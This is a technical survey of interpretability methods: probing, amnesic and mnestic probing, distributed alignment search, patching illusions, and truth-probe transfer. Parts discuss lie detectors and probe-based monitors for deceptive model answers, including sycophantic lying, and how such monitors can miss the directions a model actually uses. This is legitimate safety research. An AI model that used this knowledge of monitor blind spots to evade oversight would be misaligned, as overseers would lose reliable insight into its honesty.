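| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | BERT's accuracy, property erased | BERT's accuracy, random directions removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 classes | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
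| Part of speech, 12 classes | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could identify the starts and ends of phrases with accuracy far above the 59% expected from guessing, yet erasing this information slightly improved BERT's predictions. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and importance to BERT was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to estimate a correlation well, and the number of directions removed also varied greatly between them.

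The comparison is least informative for dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical role. INLP removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional representation, leaving almost nothing, and the random control did nearly as much damage. When the researchers hid the words from BERT, INLP removed 820 directions, more than the representation's 768 dimensions, and both INLP and the random control left an accuracy of 4.67%.

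Erasing information about the 12 parts of speech reduced BERT's accuracy on hidden determiners such as "the" from 82% to 17%, but reduced its accuracy on hidden nouns only from 43% to 34%. BERT then often replaced small grammatical words with nouns and verbs, for example predicting "say" instead of "of".

A null result applies only to the part of the network after the edit. With the words hidden, erasing information about where phrases end did the most harm at layer 6, so BERT may use this information before the final layer. A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the network uses the property, because Kumar and colleagues proved that INLP can also harm a network that doesn't use it. Elazar and colleagues partly addressed this by giving the erased labels back to BERT and retraining its output layer. This restored the original accuracy for every property except the dependency labels and the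 45 parts of speech, where accuracy reached 74% and 93%.

### Mnestic probing

Amnesic probing can also fail to detect a property that the network must be using. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) used a task in which a noun phrase in a sentence is replaced with a more general, more specific or unrelated one, and the network must judge whether the new sentence follows from the original. The correct answer depends on only two properties, how the two phrases are related and whether the context reverses the direction of inference. For example, "a dog is barking" implies "an animal is barking", but "no dog is barking" doesn't imply "no animal is barking".

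They edited the final representation of RoBERTa-large, a BERT-like model with 1,024 dimensions. The version in this table had extra training on this kind of reasoning and was 79.8% accurate before the edits.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Change in the model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between the phrases | 80.6% | 40.2% | +0.1 points |
| Direction of inference | 87.7% | 41.4% | −0.1 points |
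| Both together | 64.5% | 20.5% | +0.3 points |
| The correct answer | 78.1% | 40.6% | −1.6 points |

Amnesic probing would imply that the model hardly uses the correct answer to produce its own. Rozanova and colleagues attribute this result to the representation's high dimension. INLP removes few directions when a property has only two or three classes, and the rest of a redundant representation may still hold enough information. Removing a few random directions doesn't hurt performance either, so comparing against that control can't show whether the model uses the property.

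That explanation seems incomplete. It describes the model's final classifier as linear, but a linear classifier with 78% accuracy on the edited representations would itself be a successful linear probe, and the trained probes scored only about 41% on them. RoBERTa's standard classifier has a hidden layer, so it may have used non-linear information that INLP left behind.

Mnestic probing keeps only the directions that the probes found, whereas amnesic probing removes them. If P is the projection that INLP uses to erase a property from a representation h, amnesic probing passes Ph to the rest of the network and mnestic probing passes (I − P)h.

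The two-copy representation, h = (y, y), shows why this can help. Suppose the network's output is the sign of h₁ + h₂. Removing the first coordinate doesn't change the output, because the second still equals y. Keeping only the first coordinate also gives the correct output, so the network can obtain y from that coordinate alone.

A network can also need more than the projection on w. Suppose a network judges every film review correctly by the sign of (h·w)(1 − 0.4h₃). It needs the projection on w, since removing it makes the output zero for every review, but if we keep only that projection, the network gets the 20 sarcastic reviews wrong.

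The model's accuracy rose sharply as Rozanova and colleagues kept more directions from probes for the correct answer, for the relation between the phrases, or for that relation and the direction of inference together. When they kept directions from probes for the direction of inference alone, accuracy rose little faster than with random directions.

Three random directions sometimes matched the full representation and sometimes did much worse, so a single random control can easily mislead. Accuracy also tends to rise with the number of directions kept, whichever they are, so the useful evidence is how much faster it rises with the probes' directions than with random ones.

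### Distributed alignment search

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduces distributed alignment search (DAS), which chooses a subspace by the effect of swapping its values between inputs, without training a probe.

Their small example is a network that takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1, and reports whether both are 1. It represents them as

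h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1.8. A researcher might guess that h₁ represents x₁. To test this, take the input (0, 1), whose representation is (−0.34, 0.94), and replace h₁ with its value from the input (1, 1), which is 0.60. If the guess were right, both inputs would now count as 1 and the answer would be "true". But 0.60 + 0.94 is only 1.54, so the answer is still "false".

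The representation is the pair of inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and its projection on (0.94, 0.34) equals x₁. Swapping that projection instead gives (0.60, 1.28), whose sum is 1.88, so the answer changes to "true" as predicted.

In general, let the columns of Q be perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace. The swap is

h′ = h_base + QQᵀ(h_source − h_base).

DAS needs a hypothesis about the steps the network uses to solve its task. This hypothesis predicts the correct output after each swap. DAS then adjusts Q by gradient descent, without changing the network's weights, until the network's outputs match those predictions as often as possible.

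Geiger and colleagues trained a network to compare two pairs of objects and answer "yes" if both pairs matched or neither did, and "no" otherwise. They hypothesised that the network first computes whether each pair matches. In a layer with 16 neurons, DAS found subspaces for these two intermediate results, and swapping their values between inputs gave the predicted output 100% of the time. Swapping the best groups of individual neurons did so only 73% of the time, where chance is 50%.

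A subspace that passes this test can contain more than the hypothesised property. In a BERT model trained on a task like Rozanova and colleagues', DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". Swapping it gave the predicted output every time. But a second search divided most of this subspace into two parts, one for each word's identity, with 97% to 98% accuracy. BERT had represented which two words were present, and the relation could be worked out from them.

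A search this flexible might also find effects that have nothing to do with how a network solves its task. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on untrained networks as a check. It couldn't control the output of small ones, but it had some success when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-dimensional input. (A swap can also mislead by activating a pathway that the network doesn't normally use.)

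The original method requires researchers to choose the number of dimensions in the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns this number along with the directions.

### Why an accurate probe can miss the direction the network uses

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) used DAS as a reference point to test probes that predict numbers. They compared ordinary least squares, which minimises squared prediction error, with ridge regression, which adds a penalty of λ times the sum of squared weights.

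The difference is easiest to see along the principal components of the representation, because these are uncorrelated with one another. Each component's weight can then be calculated separately. Let zⱼ be the j-th example's coordinate on one component and fⱼ the number to predict, both with their averages subtracted. The best weight w minimises

Σⱼ (wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

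w = cov / (variance + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance of z and f, the variance is that of z, and n is the number of examples. Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0.

Even a component with no true relation to f will have a small covariance with it in a finite sample, typically of size σ_zσ_f/√n, where σ_z and σ_f are the standard deviations of z and f. Ordinary least squares divides this covariance by the variance of z, giving a weight of about σ_f/(σ_z√n). This weight comes purely from noise and grows without limit as σ_z shrinks. Ridge regression prevents this because its denominator can't fall below λ/n.

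Suppose there are 8,000 examples, f has a variance of 1, and the representation has two components. The network uses the first component, and the second hardly varies.

| Component | Variance | Covariance with f | Weight, λ = 0 | Weight, λ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used | 4 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Quiet | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 1.12 | 0.00009 |

Without the penalty, the probe gives the quiet component more than five times as much weight as the used one. This barely affects the predictions, because the quiet coordinate is always close to zero. But the probe then points mostly along the quiet component, so swapping the projection on the probe's direction would move the used coordinate only about 3% of the way from one input's value to the other's. With the penalty, the swap would move it almost all the way.

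#### The two testbeds

The first testbed was a four-layer transformer of width 64 that had learned to predict symbols from a random process that switches between three hidden states. The best prediction depends on how likely each state is, given the symbols so far. Emneby and colleagues probed for these three probabilities and could calculate exactly how editing them should change the output.

The second was Llama-2-7B, which completed sentences of the form "[name] was born in 19". The researchers used 8,000 names and probed layer 8 for the person's birth year. They then swapped the projection on the probe's direction between two people and checked whether the predicted decade changed to the other person's.

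The probe and swap errors in the table are mean squared errors. The swap error for the toy transformer comes from editing the representation so that the probe reads a chosen set of probabilities. The final column gives the angle to the DAS direction or, for the toy transformer, the larger of two angles between planes.

| Network | Method | Probe error | Swap error | Variance | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
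| Toy transformer | Least squares | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Toy transformer | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Toy transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both networks, the least-squares probe was the most accurate but had almost no effect on the output. In Llama, the error after swapping along its direction was 13.7, the same as without a swap. Birth year had been scaled to a variance of 1, so the least-squares probe explained 93% of the variance in these examples. The DAS direction, which had the greatest effect on the model's answer, explained only 31%, the least of any direction.

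Testing on new data would have revealed the problem with the least-squares probe in Llama. With a fifth of the names held out, its error rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. The same test did not reveal the problem in the toy transformer, where the least-squares probe was still about ten times more accurate than the ridge probe on held-out sequences but had almost no effect.

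Sampling noise can't explain the main toy result, because the data included every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. The low-variance components must have been related to the probabilities in some other way. One component with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounted for 91.5% of the probe's squared weights. Variation that small may be little more than rounding error, so this could be an extreme case.

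To test whether quiet components might have an effect in combination even if none did individually, the researchers ran DAS on only the 100 components that the least-squares probe weighted most in Llama. They found no direction with a meaningful effect. The ridge probe also didn't simply give the most weight to the components that varied most. It gave little weight to Llama's largest component, which had a variance of 25,570.

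Emneby and colleagues recommend trying several values of λ and choosing the one whose direction works best in interventions. They chose λ this way, so their good ridge results depend partly on causal tests. Even the best ridge direction removed only about half of the swap error in Llama. The theory covers regression on continuous quantities, but most probes are classifiers, and the problem may take a different form for them.

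### Recent cases where decoding and use come apart

Davide and Collovà (2026), in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, studied 25 cases in which the language model Minerva-7B accepted a falsehood in a question, even though the correct name could be read from its intermediate layers. One example was a question about the population of "London, capital of France". Removing the direction associated with the false name from layers 19 to 29 restored the correct answer in 11 cases and made the answer worse in three, while removing a random direction restored the correct answer in none.

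The researchers also trained a linear probe to detect false premises. Its accuracy was 77% at layer 10, but removing its direction restored none of the 25 answers and changed only three outputs. This is limited evidence that the model doesn't use the direction, because the researchers removed it from layers 19 to 29, where the probe was only about 61% accurate. The probe also detected whether a premise was false, and removing that information wouldn't necessarily make the model produce the correct name.

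Jiang found that ablating a single direction can also leave the information available elsewhere. The same caution applies to the result in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), where removing probe directions from networks that solve Sudoku puzzles and mazes had about as little effect as removing random ones.

In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) followed six Pythia models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, through training. Xun found that probes could decode the target property almost perfectly after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, but the models' own outputs took much longer to reflect it. For the largest model, the output's AUROC rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training.

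Xun then added the probe's direction to the representations to see whether this pushed the models towards the correct answer. In 43 of 48 combinations of model and training step, the effect was no larger than expected from random directions. Four of the other five effects pushed the models away from the correct answer. About two of the 48 would exceed Xun's threshold by chance, so the exceptions are hard to interpret.

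In this experiment, the probe's directions mostly never became causal, although Xun describes representations as becoming readable before they become causal. Other directions might have been causal. A smaller repeat on two OLMo-2 models showed the same pattern more weakly.

A part of the network can also affect the output even though a probe decodes little from it. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained an image model to count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the representation at one object's position between images could change the count, although probes could only weakly decode the total from those positions. In the final layers, probes decoded the total with over 90% accuracy, but swapping no longer had any effect, probably because the model had already copied the relevant information to the position it uses to produce its answer.

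The contrast was even greater in the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that random single directions distinguished two tasks with an average accuracy of 82.5%, compared with 54.0% for a direction that had a very strong effect on the model's behaviour.

Some probe directions do affect behaviour. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started with a direction in Gemma 2 9B that predicts whether the model will answer "true" or "false", and used a sparse autoencoder to find which features were responsible. Removing 16 features that ranked highly both in the probe and in their influence on the output changed 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly only in the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. So even when a probe's direction affects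 the output, its largest components may not be the ones that affect it most.

### What an unused property is still good for

A monitor only has to predict a property, so it can work even if the network ignores the direction the monitor reads. Xun draws this distinction by calling probes better sensors than levers. But if the network's behaviour doesn't depend on that direction, further training could change the direction without visibly changing the outputs, so the monitor would need retesting after each update.

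Other systems may use information that the network doesn't. If gender can be decoded from the representation of a job application, a classifier trained on that representation can discriminate by gender, whether or not the original network did. Ravichander and colleagues point out that probes are useful here because they show what information another system could extract from a representation, regardless of how it got there.

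## Can an intervention on a subspace give a false answer?

Swapping the activations in a subspace between two inputs can change a network's output exactly as a hypothesis predicts, even if the network doesn't normally use that subspace. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call this an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* It arises when the swapped subspace combines two directions: one that varies between inputs but can't affect the output, and one that could affect the output but never varies.

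### A network with three units

Their smallest example takes a number x, computes three hidden units and outputs a weighted sum of them:

h = (x, 0, x) and y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

The first unit copies the input, but its outgoing weight is zero, so Makelov and colleagues call it causally disconnected. The second has an outgoing weight of 2, but its activation is always zero, so they call it dormant. Only the third unit, h₃, carries the input to the output.

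We now patch from the input 5 into the input 1 along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The two representations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), and their projections on v are 3.54 and 0.71. The patch adds the difference, 2.83v or (2, 2, 0), to the representation of the input 1.

| Unit | Before | After | Outgoing weight | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
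| h₂ | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| h₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output | | | | 1 | 5 |

The output is 5, just as if the input had been 5. The projections on v differ only because h₁ differs, but moving along v also changes h₂, which affects the output. Patching h₁ alone leaves the output at 1 because h₁ is disconnected, and patching h₂ alone does the same because h₂ is zero for both inputs.

Patching h₃ also gives 5, so this experiment doesn't distinguish v from h₃, which normally carries the signal. Two other tests don't help much. A linear probe can read the input perfectly from the projection on v, which is x/√2. Patching everything except v gives (3, −2, 5), which leaves the output at 1, as we would expect if v held all the information the network uses. The problem shows up only when we patch h₁ and h₂ together. This gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1 even though the patch includes all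 of v.

### Evidence from GPT-2

A transformer's feed-forward blocks have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 Small, each block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of width 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activations have no effect on anything later in the model.

Makelov and colleagues studied how this model completes texts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Wang and colleagues had earlier found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward block in layer 8 seemed to contribute very little.

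Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns a subspace from the effects of swapping its values between inputs, to look for a direction representing the order of the names. They found one in the neurons of that feed-forward block and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They then patched along each direction between texts that differed only in the order of the names. Their main measure was the percentage fall in the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right name minus its score for the repeated name, before softmax. A fall of 100% means that the two scores are equal on average, and a negative value means that the difference grew.

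| Part patched | Fall in logit difference | Wrong name predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward block, whole | −8% | 0.0% |
| Feed-forward block, learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream, whole | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual stream, learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |
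| Its disconnected part only | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The learned direction in the feed-forward block cut the logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the whole block, which includes that direction, slightly increased it. Splitting the direction into connected and disconnected parts shows why. Neither part did much alone, so most of the effect came from combining them. In the residual stream, the connected part kept most of the effect. (No direction there is disconnected from everything later, so the researchers counted a direction as connected if three of the name-copying heads could read it.)

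They used several other tests:

- They compared how much the two parts of the block's direction varied. The disconnected part separated the two name orders much more clearly than the connected part did, as the illusion requires.
- They checked which attention heads write to the learned direction in the residual stream. Only those already known to carry the signal wrote different values for the two orders.
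- They repeated the search in a block with random weights, adding the change in its output to the real block's output. This produced a direction with an even stronger effect.

The last result is especially damaging because a block with random weights can't have learned anything about names. Makelov and colleagues argue that such directions probably exist in any feed-forward block between two components that communicate through the residual stream. The block receives the signal as input, so some disconnected direction will vary with the signal, and some connected direction can imitate the signal.

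Larger subspaces have the same problem. Intervening on a 100-dimensional subspace of the block cut the logit difference by 62%. Enlarging the subspace to include the connected and disconnected parts of each direction separately reduced that effect to 17%.

They found a stronger version of the illusion in factual recall. The larger GPT-2 XL completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". For pairs of facts like this one and the Colosseum's location, DAS often found a direction in a feed-forward block that, when patched, switched the answer, here to "Rome". The switch disappeared when they patched only the connected part of the direction, and patching the whole block had almost no effect.

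### Representations that never occur naturally

In the three-unit network, h₂ is always zero on real inputs, so no real input could produce the patched representation (3, 2, 1). *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that three common kinds of intervention, including DAS, produce representations outside the natural distribution.

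An activation that can't occur naturally isn't always a problem. Patching h₃ also produces one, (1, 0, 5), yet h₃ is the unit the network uses. Grant and colleagues call a divergence from natural activations harmless if later computation ignores it, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway. In one of their examples, adding the difference between two class averages moves an input from class B to class A, but the entire positive score for A comes from a ReLU unit that is zero for every natural input of either class.

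They reduced the divergence by adding a penalty to DAS that keeps patched representations close to natural ones with the same hypothesised properties. Small penalties reduced the divergence in a 7-billion-parameter language model without lowering DAS's accuracy. They warn that the penalty makes hidden pathways less likely but doesn't rule them out.

*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) chooses subspaces that depend on one another as little as possible, rather than those with the largest patching effect, so that values from different inputs can be combined more safely. It also patches only the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend.

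### Is it really an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the effects Makelov et al. call illusions are facts about distributed representations, which an interpretability method ought to find. The group includes the developers of DAS.

Their first objection is that splitting a direction into connected and disconnected parts can lead to rejecting a legitimate direction. In the three-unit network, the output depends on 2h₂ + h₃, so the only connected direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5 and most of h₃ is disconnected. Wu and colleagues calculate that patching the connected part of h₃ from 5 into 1 gives an output of only 1.8, so h₃ would count as an illusion under the test.

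That figure depends on a scaling error. The formula requires a vector of length 1, but the calculation uses (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has length 0.45. With the correct length, the patch gives (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the full output of 5. But the corrected test doesn't detect v either, because v and h₃ have the same connected part. This network has only one connected direction, so it can't show how well the test works in GPT-2, which has up to 768 connected directions.

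The correction doesn't affect their broader point about geometry. The directions in which representations vary depend on earlier layers, while the directions that affect the output depend on later ones. There is no reason for the two sets of directions to align, so even a direction the network uses will usually have a disconnected part.

They also point out that the same network has more than one valid description. Its output can be written as x − x + x, where v and h₃ each supply a copy of x and a third direction, (1, −1, 0)/√2, cancels one of them. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this. If we rotate the coordinates, v becomes the unit that carries the signal, and the other two directions become a disconnected unit and a dormant unit.

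Wu and colleagues also object to the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the misleading direction changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. The logit difference can fall by half without changing an answer, for example if the probability of the right name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually share a task, so it matters if patching just one of them halves the logit difference. For factual recall, each search for a direction used one pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that a direction trained this way probably wouldn't work for other facts.

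The two groups' measurements largely agree. Wu and colleagues repeated the search, and DAS changed about 70% of the answers when applied to the residual stream and 4% when applied to the feed-forward block.

Makelov and colleagues show that a patch can succeed even if the network doesn't normally use the patched subspace. Wu and colleagues show that a disconnected part isn't by itself a sign of error, and that calling a direction illusory requires first choosing the units. This choice is arbitrary in the three-unit network but easier to defend in GPT-2, where a rotation that made the misleading direction look natural would have to mix two separate components, the feed-forward block and the residual stream.

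### When a part does more than the whole

Both learned directions in GPT-2 had larger effects than the whole representations that contained them. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. Let Δ be the difference between the two representations, and let w be the gradient of the output, which gives its rate of change along each dimension. To first order, patching a unit direction d changes the output by

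(w·d)(d·Δ),

while patching the whole representation changes it by w·Δ. If we divide the space into perpendicular directions, their effects add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others push the output back.

In the three-unit network these formulas are exact. For the patch from 5 into 1, Δ is (4, 0, 4) and w is (0, 2, 1):

| Part patched | Change in output |
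|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0)/√2 | +4 |
| (1, −1, 0)/√2 | −4 |
| (0, 0, 1) | +4 |
| Whole representation | +4 |

A search over all directions can go further. The largest possible change is

(w·Δ + ‖w‖‖Δ‖)/2 = 8.3,

and the direction that produces it lies halfway between w and Δ. Patching it raises the output from 1 to 9.3, although the input 5 would only give 5. A training objective that always rewards a larger effect would prefer this direction to h₃.

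Researchers often train DAS with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the probability of the desired answer rises. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS with this loss on 90 tasks and 14 language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They began with the last representation before the output, where patching the whole representation has exactly the same effect as switching the input. Patching some direction could exceed this effect in 1,124 combinations of model and task, and DAS exceeded it in 1,096 of them. The median effect was between 1.64 and 3.00 times that of switching the input, depending on the model. When they changed only the objective, to match the effect of switching the input, the median result was within 3% of that effect.

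In the earlier layers of six small models, DAS had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole representation at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At 4,300 locations, it changed the output even though patching the whole representation had no significant positive effect. The median of these changes was only 4% of the effect of switching the input.

One example used Qwen2.5-0.5B and a review that said "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". At the word "cherished" in layer 10, patching the whole representation moved the model's output 9% as far as switching the input did. Patching the DAS direction moved it 86% as far, but only 9% with the attention weights held fixed. Patching the direction had worked mainly by changing how much later tokens attended to earlier ones.

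This affects published comparisons of methods. On the benchmark CausalGym, the median score of DAS was 2.1 to 3.1 times that of patching the whole representation, depending on the size of the model. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute the gap to the training objective and propose three steps for reporting a learned effect:

1. Measure the effect of patching the whole representation at the same location, either alone or together with one other part of the text.
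2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this, and don't count the excess as evidence about the location.
3. If patching the whole representation has no clear positive effect, don't treat the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also recommend repeating the patch with the attention weights held fixed.

This check would flag the misleading direction in GPT-2's feed-forward block, where the figures were 46.7% and −8%. It would miss v in the three-unit network, because v has the same effect as the whole representation. It would also flag the direction that Makelov and colleagues validated in the residual stream, which had a larger effect than the whole (140.7% compared with 123.6%), so an excess doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. Patching everything measures only the net effect, so if a network used two signals that cancelled out, the check would detect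 neither.

### Controlling an output without finding its source

A subspace can control an output even if the network doesn't store the relevant information there. Makelov and colleagues use this to explain a puzzle about ROME, a method that edits a fact by making a small change to one feed-forward block's output weights. Hase and colleagues found that these edits can work even in layers where the model doesn't seem to store the fact.

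In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction. They scored each intervention by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, where 1 means the answer became certain. Without the disconnected part of the direction, every score was below 0.001. An edit can therefore succeed by opening a path that the model doesn't normally use. Such an edit may be enough to change an answer, but it doesn't show where the model stored the original fact.

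Tanyel and Ayvaz raise a similar concern about safety. An edit trained to remove a harmful behaviour might suppress it through a new route and leave the model's usual route intact. They haven't tested this, and their results cover swaps between inputs, not permanent edits.

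## Why do probes that work on one dataset fail on another?

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect deceptive answers, and in the training data every deceptive answer happens to be long and every honest answer short. Let y be 1 for deceptive answers and −1 for honest ones, let c be 1 for long answers and −1 for short ones, and let the representation be

h₁ = y + n₁ and h₂ = 3c + n₂,

where n₁ and n₂ are independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the training data c always equals y, so both coordinates predict deception, and length is the clearer clue. The best linear probe therefore gives h₂ three times the weight of h₁.

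| Test data | Probe on h₁ and h₂ | Probe on h₁ only |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive answers are always long, as in training | 99.9% | 84.1% |
| Length has nothing to do with deception | 50.2% | 84.1% |
| Deceptive answers are always short | 0.6% | 84.1% |

A confound is a feature that correlates with the label in one dataset but not in general. Held-out examples from the same dataset don't expose it, because the confound predicts the label there too. More training data of the same kind won't help, and neither will a control task, since the probe isn't memorising anything. Including short deceptive answers and long honest ones in the training data does help. If length is unrelated to deception in that data, the best weight for h₂ is zero.

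### Truth and negation

Truth probes use a language model's representation of a statement to predict whether the statement is true. As *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) recounts, Azaria and Mitchell trained an early probe on affirmative statements, and Levinstein and Herrmann found that it failed on the same kinds of statement with "not" inserted. Marks and Tegmark then showed that probes trained on both affirmative and negated statements could work on both, but the reason remained unclear.

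To explain this, Bürger and colleagues modelled the representation of a statement as

h = μ + τ t_G + τp t_P.

Here μ is the average representation for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The general truth direction, t_G, always points from false to true. The polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, does so only when the statements are affirmative, and points the opposite way when they contain a negation. t_P may reflect only whether the things in the sentence belong together, as Paris and France do, whatever the sentence asserts about them.

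If all the training statements are affirmative, p is always 1 and the representation is μ + τ(t_G + t_P). No amount of such data can separate the two directions. A probe that points from the average false statement to the average true one will point along t_G + t_P. Relative to μ, it gives a negated statement the score

τ(t_G − t_P)·(t_G + t_P) = τ(‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²).

The probe therefore classifies negated statements correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, fails to separate true ones from false ones if the two vectors are equally long, and gives every one the wrong label if t_P is longer.

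Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, where a probe trained on affirmative statements failed to separate true from false negated statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of the closely related Llama-3.1-8B. From layer 4 onwards, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities were almost perfect on new statements of that kind. But in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was about 0, so they ranked false statements above true ones nearly every time. In the middle layers, the probes worked on both affirmative and negated statements.

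The variance along the two directions changed roughly as the formula requires. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the variance related to truth and t_G about 10%. At layer 12 each explained about 33%, and in later layers t_G explained more than t_P. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the model represents truth in two dimensions only during one stage of its processing.

Training on affirmative and negated statements together let Bürger and colleagues build a better lie detector from t_G. They tested it on 104 clear-cut replies that LLaMA3-8B gave in role-playing scenarios, such as an estate agent selling a house with termites. The detector was 95% accurate, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression trained on the same statements. (Their later slides on *Truth is Universal* give 93.8%.)

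They also removed both truth directions and found that a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities. A probe trained after this removal on affirmative and negated statements no longer worked on other datasets, so the remaining information seems to have been specific to the topic. A probe trained on a single topic can pick up this topic-specific information along with t_G.

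### How far do truth probes transfer?

Probes trained on affirmative statements seem to transfer better to negated ones in more capable models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) tested this on six topics. Probes on Llama-2-7B failed on all six, those on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on four, and those on Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct succeeded on all six.

Probes can still fail to transfer on harder statements. Poulis and colleagues tested claims such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. With two cities, the model can check each one without really counting, so the two tasks may involve different computations. Sentence length could also be a confound, since longer lists make longer sentences.

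Even a change in the prompt can change the direction a probe learns. When Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before simple factual statements, the probes trained with the question were almost perpendicular, in some layers, to those trained without it.

Other researchers have trained probes to predict whether a model's own answers are correct. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that these probes generally failed on new question-answering tasks in three models with up to 8 billion parameters. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) tested true-or-false probes on 16 models and concludes that the probes detect proxies for truth, mixed with spurious correlations.

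Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that failed transfer doesn't prove that a model lacks a general truth direction, because training on one domain may simply not find it. They tested this on Llama-3.3-70B with five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. They added two kinds of lying:

- In sycophantic lying, the model abandons its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert.
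- In expectation-inverted lying, the prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person, so a true statement breaks the instructions and counts as the lie.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain, and probes for the five kinds of truth worked well on one another's domains. The truth probes scored about 0.55 on both kinds of lying, hardly better than chance. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth. A score below 0.5 makes some sense because the expectation-inverted dataset labels true statements as lies.

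A single probe trained on all the domains did well on all of them. Ying and colleagues take this as evidence for a general direction that the separate probes had missed, but a probe could also do this without one. Suppose a model represents truth in one domain along the first coordinate, h₁, and in another along the second, h₂, and each coordinate is zero in the other domain. The probe h₁ + h₂ would work in both domains even though they share no truth direction, and it would fail in a third domain that used only h₃. Ying and colleagues suggest that their general directions may be combinations of domain-specific ones. They recommend training lie detectors on very diverse data but warn that the detectors may still miss new kinds of deception.

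After Ying and colleagues removed the directions that predicted truth in every domain, they still found domain-specific directions, which predicted truth accurately in one domain and were close to chance in the others.

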